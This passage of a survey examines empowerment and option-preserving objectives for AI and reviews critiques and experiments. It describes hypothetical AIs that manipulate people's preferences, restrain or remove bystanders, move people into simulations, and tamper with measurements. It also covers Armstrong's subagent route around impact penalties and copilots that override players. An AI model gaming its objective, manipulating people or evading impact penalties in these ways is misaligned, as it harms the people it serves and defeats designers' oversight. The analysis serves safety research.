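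Cannell's suggestion to count only the futures a person could realistically reach would deal with the encryption. However, the AI could restore the full 20 bits by giving the person a searchable table showing what each set of answers does. The person could then choose deliberately, but one slip could still be fatal and nobody else would have any say.

### A simulated world for one person

An AI could also raise a person's score by moving them into a simulation they fully control. Suppose someone makes ten yes-or-no decisions a day, and each has the wrong result one time in ten because of bad weather, broken machines or other people. Each decision then gives 0.53 bits, like the noisy switch, or about 5.3 bits a day. If every decision works in the simulation, the same ten give 10 bits.

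State-based empowerment doesn't prevent this, because the simulation runs on a physical computer and the person's decisions determine what is in its memory. A designer could leave computer memory out of the measured state, but this would also leave out the novels, emails and bank records that people keep on computers.

Cannell might not object to moving people into a simulation. He hopes that people will eventually live as software, and he predicts in his article that a truly altruistic AI would probably support this while a selfish one would not. Much would then depend on whether people in the simulation could still influence the world outside, including the computer that keeps them alive. An AI with a long enough horizon has a reason to protect that computer, but it can protect it without giving the people inside any control over it.

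In the comments on Cannell's article, JenniferRM imagines an AI that leaves people half-preserved and mutilated and makes happy parodies of them. Cannell replies that this would be a failure to recognise a person's future self, which any AI that cares about people has to avoid, whatever its objective. This is true, but maximising empowerment makes the problem worse, because it gives the AI a reason to accept a more powerful successor in place of a faithful copy.

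### Changing what a person wants

Byrnes imagines an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give to a person on Tuesday or brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry, so that they gather more resources for the rest of their life. The gift is good and the brainwashing is bad, but Byrnes doesn't see how the empowerment formula would distinguish them.

Changing what a person wants doesn't immediately change their channel capacity, because capacity doesn't depend on what they choose. But it does change where they are likely to end up, so it affects the score if an AI predicts the person's later situations and scores those. Suppose someone's savings grow by 5 percent a year and they spend the growth on holidays. After 30 years, they have as much as they started with, but if the AI persuades them never to take a holiday, they have 4.3 times as much. If their options grow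 in proportion to their savings, this adds log₂ 4.3, or about 2.1 bits. A gift that made them 4.3 times as rich would add the same amount.

Cannell answers that an AI more capable than humans could generate wealth for a person more effectively than it could make them a better earner. This is probably true of earning, but it doesn't apply to spending. A person who spends the growth ends up with less than a quarter of what they could have had, however much the AI gives them. Because empowerment is a logarithm, persuading them to stop spending the growth adds 2.1 bits whether they are rich or poor.

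Cannell accepts some influence of this kind. He writes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that persuading people to become more empowered would be an easy gain for an AI. People's minds could eventually become the main limit on their empowerment, which would give the AI a reason to alter those minds. He expects, based on his convergence argument, that these changes would be in people's long-term interest.

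When Steiner presses him in the comments, Cannell says an AI would have no incentive to change a person's long-term goals, though it might want to change how much they discount the future. He considers this a minor change, but it determines whether the person with the savings ever goes on holiday. Steiner points out that an AI could also leave a person's goals alone and stop those goals from having any effect.

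### Other people as noise

When an AI computes empowerment for one person, everyone else is part of that person's environment, so other people's freedom lowers the score whenever it makes the results of the person's actions less predictable. The following example is original but uses only the standard formula.

Suppose Ann and Ben live in a house where the lamp on the stairs has a switch at each end, and flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. Each evening, they decide at the same moment whether to flip their own switch. If Ben decides by tossing a coin, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever Ann does, so her empowerment is zero. If he flips his switch with probability 0.1, she has 0.53 bits, and if he never flips it, she has 1 bit. So an AI that maximises Ann's empowerment gains by sending Ben away or making him follow a fixed timetable. It might gain even more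 by making him carry out Ann's orders, because she could then control whatever he can reach.

Adding up both people's empowerment doesn't solve the problem, because each person's score depends on the other's habits.

| Situation | Ann | Ben | Ann and Ben as a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flip at random | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Ann flips at random, Ben never flips | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
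| Neither ever flips | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Neither ever flips, and Ben's switch is disconnected | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The total for the two people is highest when neither ever uses the lamp. In the comments, Cannell says he is unsure how to combine different people's empowerment and suggests that treating them as a single coordinated agent might be enough. That would remove the reward for restraining Ben, but also any penalty for disconnecting his switch.

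Other people also grow food and repair bridges, so getting rid of them would usually reduce Ann's empowerment by far more than one bit. This protects them only as long as the AI can't do their work itself. Cannell acknowledges that an AI serving a narrow group of people might try to end human reproduction, though he expects this tendency to disappear as the group gets wider. Researchers can also measure harm to bystanders in simulations.

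### Finding the maximum and reaching it

Thought experiments like these show which world scores highest on a formula, or at least that some terrible world scores higher than a good one. We can use them to predict what an agent would do if it understood the world well, planned without limit and could build anything. They can't show that training would produce an agent that behaves this way, because a learning agent has to discover a high-scoring arrangement before it can be rewarded for it.

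The encryption device, for example, adds nothing to the score until it is complete. If building it takes 40 steps with four possible actions at each, an agent that acts at random will succeed about once in 4⁴⁰, or roughly 10²⁴, attempts. An agent that plans with a good model of the world might think of the device without having tried it. Other arrangements raise the score at every step. If Ben flips his switch one evening in ten, persuading him to flip it one evening in twenty raises Ann's capacity from 0.53 to 0.71 bits. An agent that learns from small improvements could easily keep going in that direction.

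In the comments, Cannell sketches an AI that samples futures according to both how likely they are and how well they score, instead of searching for the highest score. Suppose it weights futures by the number of options they offer and considers the enciphering box a billion times less likely than an ordinary plan worth 10 bits. If the box is worth 20 bits, it offers 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many options, so the AI will choose it about once for every million times it chooses the ordinary plan. If the box is worth 40 bits, it offers 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as many options, and the AI will choose the two about equally often. Cannell's design makes extreme plans less likely, but a high enough score can overcome this.

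### Collapse, manipulation and tampering

An AI can arrange a high score in three broad ways, which need different remedies. In a collapse, it makes the world simpler, for example by removing people whose behaviour is hard to predict. In manipulation, it changes the world or a person to suit the formula. In tampering, it changes the measurement.

| Type | Examples | Would a more accurate measurement help? |
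|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Sending Ben away; leaving only an archive of human history | No, because the score is already accurate |
| Manipulation | The encryption device; the enciphering box; talking someone out of ever spending money | No, because the score is already accurate |
| Tampering | Writing readings through a delusion box; overwriting the calculated number of bits | Yes, if the AI can't also corrupt the new measurement |

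Only tampering is wireheading in the strict sense. Some cases could belong to more than one group. The simulated world, for example, counts as manipulation if the AI correctly reports that a person controls the contents of a computer's memory, but as tampering if the AI makes the scoring system record those contents as events in the outside world.

Independent evidence, such as a report from someone who checks the lamps in the warehouse, can expose tampering. But if the same person inspected Ann's lamp every evening after Ben had gone, they would find that it always does what she wants. To discover what was wrong, they would have to ask about Ben, whom the score doesn't take into account.

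## Simulated agents that pursue or protect their own options

Researchers can run an agent in a simulated world to see which high-scoring arrangements it actually reaches. In the simplest experiments, the world contains no people, and the agent pursues or protects only its own options. Most of the best-known of these experiments date from 2013 to 2020. Some agents behaved sensibly without any task reward, while others were distracted by features that a designer could have added by accident.

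### Empowerment without a task

Calculating empowerment exactly means considering every sequence of actions and every outcome. An agent with five actions and a horizon of five steps has only 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, but a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to estimate empowerment directly from images. One neural network proposes sequences of actions. A second network, the decoder, sees the situation before and after a sequence and guesses which one the agent carried out. The more distinct the effects of the agent's actions, the better the decoder can guess. In symbols,

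I(A;S) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q,

where q is the probability the decoder gives to the correct sequence. If the agent uses four sequences equally often, H(A) is 2 bits. A decoder that always gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 shows that the agent has at least 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 bits of control. A poor decoder can miss control that the agent has, but apart from sampling error it can't invent any.

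Mohamed and Rezende first tested the method in worlds with at most 400 states, where they could also calculate empowerment exactly. In a world with two rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values. Empowerment was highest in the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room and near the doors between two rooms.

They then tried changing worlds, in which the agent always chose the action that led to the highest expected empowerment. In a world with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. In a maze that was filling with lava, the agent built a wall to keep the lava out. In a 3D simulation, it learned to escape from a predator that would have moved it to a random place. Nobody had rewarded it for opening doors or surviving, but being caught would have lowered its empowerment.

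In these worlds, almost everything that increased control was also useful, which made empowerment look attractive. If one of them had contained something like the echo command, which gives a different observation for every sequence of actions, an agent that maximised empowerment could have preferred it to the key.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, approached the same idea from physics. They considered all the paths a system could follow from its present state x over a time τ and measured how varied those paths are:

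S(x, τ) = −k Σ Pr(path | x) ln Pr(path | x),

where k is a physical constant and the sum stands for an integral over all paths. They then applied a force to part of the system in the direction that increases S fastest.

"Causal Entropic Forces" reports four simulations in which a force pushes a system towards states with more possible future paths. A particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc stuck inside. Two discs in separate compartments pulled both ends of a string at the same time and brought another disc within reach. The force had to be strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics, and the time horizon had to be longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

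Unlike empowerment, this measure counts variety from any source, including random disturbances from the environment. In a completely deterministic system the force disappears, but empowerment can still be high.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the force should also be zero in the two simpler simulations. For example, a walker might toss a coin at each step to decide whether to go left or right, and stay where it is if a wall blocks the way. Each step has two equally likely results, so ten steps give 10 bits of path entropy whether the walker starts in the middle or beside a wall, and moving in either direction doesn't increase the entropy. Kappen derives the same result for a system with equally strong random noise everywhere, and argues that the elastic walls in the simulations don't change it. He allows that the tool and string puzzles might be different if part of the system is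 hidden. If he is right, the formula can't explain why the particle moved to the centre or the pole stayed up.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker*. *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013) reports their objection that the physics was made up, since real particles don't obviously behave this way. Ball, a science writer, replies that physicists often learn something by studying invented laws. Davis told him that AI researchers look for explanatory or computational power and care very little about simplicity. Ball came to share their doubts about a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, which claimed that its software could "earn money trading stocks, without being told to do so". He wondered whether it had made real money or only performed acceptably in a simple simulation. The four puzzles give little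 support to the larger claim, because each contained few objects and opening up more paths also solved it.

### Random screens and dark rooms

Curiosity can also produce useful behaviour without a task reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The only reward was the agent's error in predicting what would happen next. One version collected more points than a random player in 75 percent of the Atari games, and another reached 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros*. The agents usually avoided dying because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

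Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game because it could accidentally reveal the game's goal. An agent that merely tries to prolong *Breakout*, for example, will score well. They suggest that curiosity worked because game designers keep giving players new things to discover. In a few games, a curious agent scored worse than a random one.

Burda and colleagues also tested a well-known weakness of curious agents. They used a maze of nine rooms, where an agent earned a reward of 1 for getting from the first room to the ninth. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents that were also curious typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a television and an action that switched it to a random channel slowed learning drastically, although with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The distraction was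 therefore not always permanent, at least for agents that also had a goal.

The television works like the source of random observations that the entropy-seeking agents in *AIXIjs* watched constantly. It keeps causing prediction errors, no matter how well the agent understands it.

Researchers have known about this problem since 1991. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed solution was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. A later method predicts only the image features that help identify the agent's action. This can filter out noise unrelated to the agent, but it fails when the agent has a remote control, because its own action then causes the noise. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) describes training that pushes the internal representations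 of successive images closer together. The representations of random pictures then converge on their average, which is easy to predict.

The television was still a distraction in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), where the agent carries it and can watch at any time. Both a standard curiosity method and an improved version, which rewards novel kinds of surprise, gave their highest curiosity rewards for watching television. The improved version earned a moderately higher average task reward than the standard one, 0.9 against 0.85, but only the improved version outperformed an agent without curiosity.

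Rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise causes the opposite problem. The surprise of an observation is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent's model assigned to that observation. In a dark room that never changes, the agent soon predicts each observation with probability 1, so its surprise is zero. It will stay there unless it has another reason to leave.

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) applied this objective to unstable worlds. Its agent alternates between learning which observations are common and changing its behaviour to make its observations more predictable. Without any task reward, it learned to play *Tetris* and *Doom*, to keep a simulated humanoid from falling and to escape enemies in a maze. In *Tetris*, pieces keep arriving even if the player does nothing, so the player can keep the board familiar only by clearing rows.

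SMiRL avoids the dark room because these worlds don't contain one, but its objective would still favour it. If the *Tetris* agent could cover its camera, it would see the same black image at every step and have no reason to clear rows. If lying on the floor were as predictable as standing, the humanoid would have no reason to get up.

An example with three screens shows how these signals differ. One screen is always black, one shows one of 256 pictures at random, and one shows whichever of those pictures the agent selects. The figures apply once the agent has learned how the screens work.

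| Screen | Surprise per picture that the agent can't avoid | Empowerment over one step |
|---|---|---|
| Always black | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random pictures | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| Pictures the agent selects | 0 bits | 8 bits |

An agent rewarded for prediction errors watches the random pictures. An agent that minimises surprise watches the black screen or leaves the third screen on one picture. An agent that maximises empowerment sits in front of the third screen.

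### Penalties for losing options

Designers can also give an agent an ordinary task and use options only to limit the damage it does along the way. Suppose a robot has to cross a room that contains a box. If its reward doesn't depend on the box, it may push the box into a corner, where the robot can't get behind it to move it out. A penalty for lost options could discourage this without designers having to list everything the robot shouldn't disturb.

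Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, relative reachability, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The reachability of state s from state c is

R(c; s) = max over plans of the average of γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps needed to get from c to s and γ is a discount factor. A state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.35 when γ is 0.9, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. As γ approaches 1, reachability becomes the probability of ever getting there. The penalty compares the current state c with a baseline b, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

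penalty = average over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0).

The penalty counts only losses relative to the baseline. If a vase would have fallen over anyway, the same states are lost in the baseline, so the agent is not penalized for losing them.

In a room of five by five cells, a box in the middle can reach all 25 positions. A box against a wall can only slide along it, so it can reach five positions, and a box in a corner is stuck in one. With γ close to 1, the penalty is 20/25 = 0.80 for pushing the box from the middle to a wall and 24/25 = 0.96 for pushing it into a corner. A penalty based only on whether the robot could restore the original state would treat the two pushes as equally bad.

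Turner, whose theorem says that power helps with most goals, developed a related method with other colleagues in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Designers give the agent some auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue. The penalty measures how much an action changes its ability to achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The designers usually divide the penalty by the total the agent could collect after doing nothing, multiply it by a chosen weight, and subtract it from the task reward.

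Suppose an agent could collect rewards of 10, 8 and 2 under three auxiliary goals if it waited, and 7, 8 and 5 if it acted. The penalty for acting is 3 + 0 + 3 = 6, or 0.3 after division by 20. Unlike relative reachability, this method penalises the gain on the third goal as well as the loss on the first. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that counting both gains and losses helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve specific abilities. Counting gains also discourages the agent from gathering power, which would increase what it could collect under many auxiliary goals at once.

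The method is meant for designers who expect to get the task reward wrong at first. Correcting it later helps only if the agent hasn't already made the correct goal unattainable. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that in small gridworlds the agents earned their task reward, kept states reachable and avoided side effects, even though nobody had specified what counted as a side effect. The auxiliary goals were reward functions drawn uniformly at random. Turner and colleagues later tested the method in SafeLife, a set of larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, and found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects.

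Random goals can protect something a designer cares about, as the box shows. Suppose a random goal assigns an independent reward to every complete state of the room, including the box's position. Pushing the box into the corner removes 96 percent of those states, so there is a 96 percent chance that it removes the one with the highest reward. A patient agent would need only one random goal to notice this loss. Pushing the box against the wall removes 80 percent of the states, so the chance that five random goals all keep their highest-reward states is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

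Random goals work here because a permanent change to one object makes many complete states unreachable. For the same reason, they can't distinguish important changes from trivial ones. The penalty is the same whether the box contains medicine or rubbish that someone wants in the corner. Raising the weight on the penalty makes the agent more cautious in both cases.

### Building a second agent

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent could satisfy such a penalty by building another agent. His 2020 forum post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* uses the example of a robot in a gridworld. The robot earns its task reward by reaching a blue button. The penalty has one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button, so it depends on how quickly the robot could get there. The parts for a second robot lie nearby.

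With the penalty as Turner defined it, the first robot can proceed as follows.

1. It assembles the second robot beside itself. It could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so it pays no penalty.
2. It programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and whatever it likes after that.
3. It switches the second robot on. During those two turns it could still set off for the red button without interference, so it again pays nothing.
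4. It does nothing from then on. Doing nothing is the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

A designer could close part of the loophole by instead comparing the world with one in which the first robot had never acted. Suppose the first robot starts eight steps from the red button and γ is 0.9, so the value it could attain there is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. A short route to the blue button passes three steps from the red one, where the attainable value would be 0.9³, or 0.73, so the first robot has to take a long detour to avoid a penalty. The second robot can take the short route because its position doesn't affect how quickly the first robot could reach the red button. This avoids a penalty only if the first robot can't order the second to the red button, since that would raise the attainable value. The second robot also can't press the red button without triggering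 a penalty. The rule therefore restricts only the robots' actual behavior, although it was meant to restrict what the first robot could do.

The loophole is smaller for penalties on losses. If there is only one set of legs and the first robot gives them away, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss. It could avoid the penalty by keeping command of the second robot, but then it would not have lost the ability to reach the button. Armstrong concludes that second agents undermine the purpose of attainable utility preservation much more than that of relative reachability, which is meant to keep states within reach.

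The objection holds even without a second agent. A robot that disabled its own steering could roll straight past the red button, because it could no longer turn towards the button. In general, an agent can reduce a penalty on its future abilities by restricting its own future actions.

Banning second agents would require defining them. In *tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis*, Armstrong warns that an agent could build something that falls just outside an imperfect definition. In the later post, he points out that a boulder rolling past the red button would affect the penalty in the same way as a robot programmed to go straight.

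Commenters on the later post disagreed about how serious this is. One traced the loophole to the comparison with doing nothing and considered removing that comparison, but noted that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. This commenter expected complex worlds to need more complex measures that account for who is responsible for what. Another answered that simple measures already scale well to complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction. A third suggested using the previous state of the world as the baseline. Armstrong replied that this would not prevent the agent from building a second agent and would cause problems with rewards that vary over time.

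Another possible repair compares what would happen over many turns of inaction after each action, which would expose a second robot that waits two turns and then acts. Armstrong agrees that the second robot could not be completely free under this version. But once the first robot stops acting, the penalty works like the comparison with a world in which it never acted, so the weaker loophole remains.

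Armstrong designed the robots' behaviour by hand. His examples prove that the penalties permit it, but not that a learning agent would discover it. The examples also show manipulation rather than wireheading, because the penalty accurately reflects that the first robot's abilities haven't changed.

### Worlds with fixed sensors

In most of the experiments above, the agent had no means of tampering. Mohamed and Rezende's agent could move, pick up a key or lay a brick, but it could not tamper with the images it received or the program that estimated its empowerment. The curious agent could change the channel on a television inside the maze, but it could not tamper with the camera's view of the maze. The absence of wireheading in such worlds is therefore not evidence about whether an agent would wirehead if it could.

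If an agent has a tampering action and never uses it in 300 independent runs, an observer can be about 95 percent confident that it would use the action in less than 1 percent of similar runs. If the agent has no such action, 300 runs without tampering give no more evidence than one run about whether it would tamper if it could.

Fixed sensors do make other failures easier to interpret. When a curious agent watches television, the experimenter knows that the picture really changed and that the agent's reward was calculated correctly, so the fault must lie in what the signal rewards. A related failure occurred when Burda and colleagues let curious agents control both paddles in *Pong*. The rallies became so long that the emulator began to cycle through random background colours and stopped responding to the agents. The agents had accidentally reached a part of the simulation that its designers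 never meant anyone to see.

To test for wireheading, a designer would have to add an action that overwrites the agent's observations, as Hibbard did in his world of three variables, and keep a separate record of the true state. The record is easy to keep in a simulation because the program already stores the position of every wall and box. The designer could then calculate empowerment once from the agent's images and once from the stored state, and look for a gap between the two results like the one in the warehouse with the dark lamps.

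## Simulations and user trials of assistants that increase a person's options

An assistant that increases someone else's options is easier to judge than an agent that increases its own, because researchers can check whether the other person gets what they want. Four studies published since 2020 trained such assistants and recorded whether the person they served succeeded. Only one study included real people. The other three replaced the person with a program that had its own goal.

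### Freeing a trapped person

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, put a simulated person on a grid with blocks too heavy for them to move. The person walks straight towards a goal whenever the way is clear. An assistant can slide the blocks into free neighbouring cells, but it can't see the goal. In some trials two blocks trap the person in a corner, and in others four blocks surround them at the centre.

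The assistant estimates the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 random paths and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states, which include the positions of the blocks. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with ones that try to infer the goal by updating the probability of each candidate goal as the person moves. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, and the average number of steps in the trials where they did.

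| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every cell as a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
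| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference worked best when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When it failed, the assistant had usually pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block and gave the assistant no further clues, so neither made progress before the trial ended after 1,000 steps. An assistant that maximises empowerment would move that block, because the person could then reach more cells.

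At the centre of the grid, the person needed about two and a half times as many steps with this assistant as with one that knew the goal. The task suited the measure because freeing a trapped person helps with almost any goal they could have. Du and colleagues chose these starting positions because trapped people need help most.

### Landing with a copilot

Du and colleagues needed a faster measure for their trial with real people, so they simulated only ten random runs from each position and used the variance of the end positions as the score. On the grid, an assistant using this score still freed the person in at least 99 percent of trials, but the person took an average of 8.79 steps from the corner and 6.71 from the centre.

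Variance measures how far apart the end positions are, not how many there are. Suppose a person is equally likely to end up at either end of a ten-metre corridor. The variance is 25 and the empowerment is at most 1 bit. If they are instead equally likely to stop at any of 11 points spaced a metre apart, the variance falls to 10, even though the number of outcomes rises from 2 to 11. Variance also can't distinguish control from noise. A gusty wind would spread out the end positions and raise the score without giving anyone more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

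The trial used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot program sees the player's commands and can replace them, but it can't see the flags. Du and colleagues trained two kinds of copilot. Both earned reward for landing the craft between the flags, and one also earned a small bonus for the variance of the end positions.

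The first tests paired the copilots with four deliberately flawed artificial pilots. Without help, one that chose a wrong action 30 percent of the time landed in 11.6 percent of games. The ordinary copilot reduced this to 8.5 percent, while the copilot with the bonus raised it to 30.7 percent. The bonus also helped a pilot that did nothing and one that never used the main thruster. It made almost no difference to a pilot that tended to repeat its last action.

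Twenty people then each practised for 25 games and played 50 with each copilot, in an order that varied between players. They landed in 17 percent of games with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the copilot that had the bonus, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Players also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 7 against 5.55. They also reported more control with it, 4.7 against 3.6, but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. Several players said this copilot steadied the craft and slowed it down but left them less able to steer sideways.

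This is good evidence that a bonus for controllability can help people operate a difficult machine. But the designers also rewarded both copilots for landing, so the comparison doesn't test whether empowerment can replace knowing what people want.

### Whether hovering is a tuning problem

As Du and colleagues gave the bonus more weight, the copilot did more to keep the craft steady. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, so it never landed.

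For example, suppose landing earns 100 points and ends the game, a craft can hover for 1,000 steps, and the variance while it hovers averages 2. With a weight of 0.001, hovering for the whole game earns a bonus of 2 points, so landing is far better. With a weight of 0.1, hovering earns 200 points, which beats landing. The two are equal at a weight of 0.05. If the craft could hover for 10,000 steps, they would be equal at 0.005, so a weight that was safe in the short game could be much too high in the longer one.

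Cannell attributes the hovering to tuning. The copilot works as intended when empowerment is given the right weight, and he says almost every machine-learning system fails with some settings. The critic who raised the examples of the submarine and the protesters disagrees, arguing that if empowerment were safe to maximise, giving it more weight shouldn't turn an assistant into an obstacle.

Cannell is right that a useful weight exists, but Du and colleagues found it by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with the artificial pilots and counting successful landings. They could do this only because they knew that the pilots wanted to land. Designers who use empowerment because they don't know what people want can't count successes this way, and the empowerment score would be high even while the craft hovered.

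The successful copilot combined a small amount of empowerment with a reward for landing. The experiment therefore fits Cannell's full proposal, which adds learned human values for the short term, better than it fits the claim that empowerment is safe to maximise.

### Counting the states another agent can reach

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, removed the task reward and trained assistants only to increase the choices of another agent, which they call the leader. They measured choice in three ways:

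- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Suppose the leader will end up in one of four cells, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its discrete choice is 4, or 2 bits on a base-2 log scale, but its entropic choice is only 1.36 bits because one cell is much more likely than the others. All three measures depend on what the leader tends to do, so they resemble effective empowerment more than channel capacity. An assistant could try to raise entropic choice by moving at random, since its own position is part of the state. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by calculating the leader's entropy while holding the assistant's actions fixed.

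In the simplest test, the leader has to pass through a door to reach an apple, and the door stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch. In another test, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead-end corridor. The leader needs no help in this test, but the assistant can block its way by standing in the corridor's entrance.

Assistants that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choices held the door open and kept away from the corridor. An assistant with a short horizon and a low discount factor, which gave little weight to later steps, didn't open the door. The worst combination, a short horizon with a high discount factor, produced an assistant that deliberately blocked the corridor.

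This happens because the one-step score in the earlier grid example is 2.32 bits in the middle of a room but only 1 bit at the closed end of a corridor. An assistant that adds up these scores over a long period gets a higher total when the leader stays in the room, so it keeps the leader away from the apple. A horizon of 12 steps is effectively unlimited on this small grid, so the leader can reach the same set of cells from anywhere. Walking into the corridor therefore doesn't lower the score, but blocking the entrance does, because it removes cells from the set.

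Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the method of Du and colleagues with every horizon from 1 to 12 steps. The assistant opened the door only with horizons of 2 to 5, and left the corridor clear only with horizons of 1 and 2. Only a horizon of 2 therefore passed both tests, and the original software's horizon of 10 failed both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that this is because the measure mixes the assistant's own empowerment with the leader's.

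### Foraging, tag and sharing resources

The assistants also did well in larger games. In one, two agents can collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a leader with a cooperative partner, then replaced the partner with an assistant that received no reward for apples. This assistant was trained only to increase the leader's immediate choice, but it helped to collect about as many apples as an assistant that shared the leader's reward.

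In a game of tag, three assistants trained to increase a leader's choices learned to protect it by getting in the way of three pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the assistants were trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because that reward arrived mainly when a pursuer caught the leader, while the measure of choice gave the assistants feedback at every step.

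They also tested a non-spatial problem, in which an assistant distributed three kinds of resource between two consumers who each wanted only two of them. When the assistant distributed resources at random, about 34 percent of attempts to consume one failed. This fell to about 8 percent both for an assistant that knew what the consumers wanted and for one that maximised entropic choice.

Before training the assistants, Franzmeyer and colleagues checked whether immediate choice rises when the leader does well. This table gives choice as a percentage of its highest possible value.

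| Game | Leader's partners | Immediate choice | Leader's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Acting at random | 19.1% | 4.0% of the maximum |
| Foraging | Cooperative | 55.3% | 94.3% of the maximum |
| Tag | Acting at random | 26.9% | −7.55 |
| Tag | Cooperative | 56.7% | −2.11 |

Choice and reward rose together in both games, but the comparison covers only two conditions in each, and the formula doesn't guarantee that they will. In the foraging game, the leader estimates how much reward each of its five actions will bring and favours the better ones. If it expects the same from all five, the uncertainty of its next action is at its maximum, log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, whether it expects 10 apples or none. An assistant could therefore get the highest score by making every action equally useless. That didn't happen here. A leader waiting beside an apple for a partner who never came still strongly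 preferred to stay where it was, so its score was low.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice in the foraging and tag games because longer horizons took too much computation. They paired this one-step horizon with discount factors of 0.9 or more, the same kind of combination that led to the blocked corridor. The assistants did well because a leader who was doing well in these games usually had many possible next moves. They might have done worse in a game whose prize lay at the end of a corridor.

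### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Most of the measures so far need either a simulator or a table of how each state leads to the next, and both become impractical as the world gets more complex. Immediate choice needs neither, but it covers only the next step. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which proved the lower bound on average reward, also introduced a way to learn effective empowerment from experience.

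The method trains a neural network with a matching game. The network sees a situation, the actions the assistant and the person have just taken, and a batch of later states, only one of which really followed. It learns to give the true match a higher score than the others. A companion network plays the same game without seeing the person's action. If knowing the action makes the later state much easier to pick out, the action had a large influence. Apart from a constant, the difference between the two scores estimates

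log₂ [ P(later state | situation, person's action) / P(later state | situation) ],

where both probabilities also take account of what the assistant did. Suppose the person steps left, and a certain later state then has a probability of 1/2. If its probability was only 1/8 before anyone knew which way the person would step, the ratio is 4 and the assistant earns log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Averaged over many steps, these rewards give the effective empowerment.

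Myers and colleagues tested the assistant on the grid used by Du and colleagues, with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, it eventually did about as well as the earlier method but took longer to learn. With more blocks, it did much better than the earlier method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

They then used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the part of the person. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

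| Assistant | Asymmetric kitchen | Ring-shaped kitchen | Cramped kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the person's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Uses the method of Du and colleagues | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

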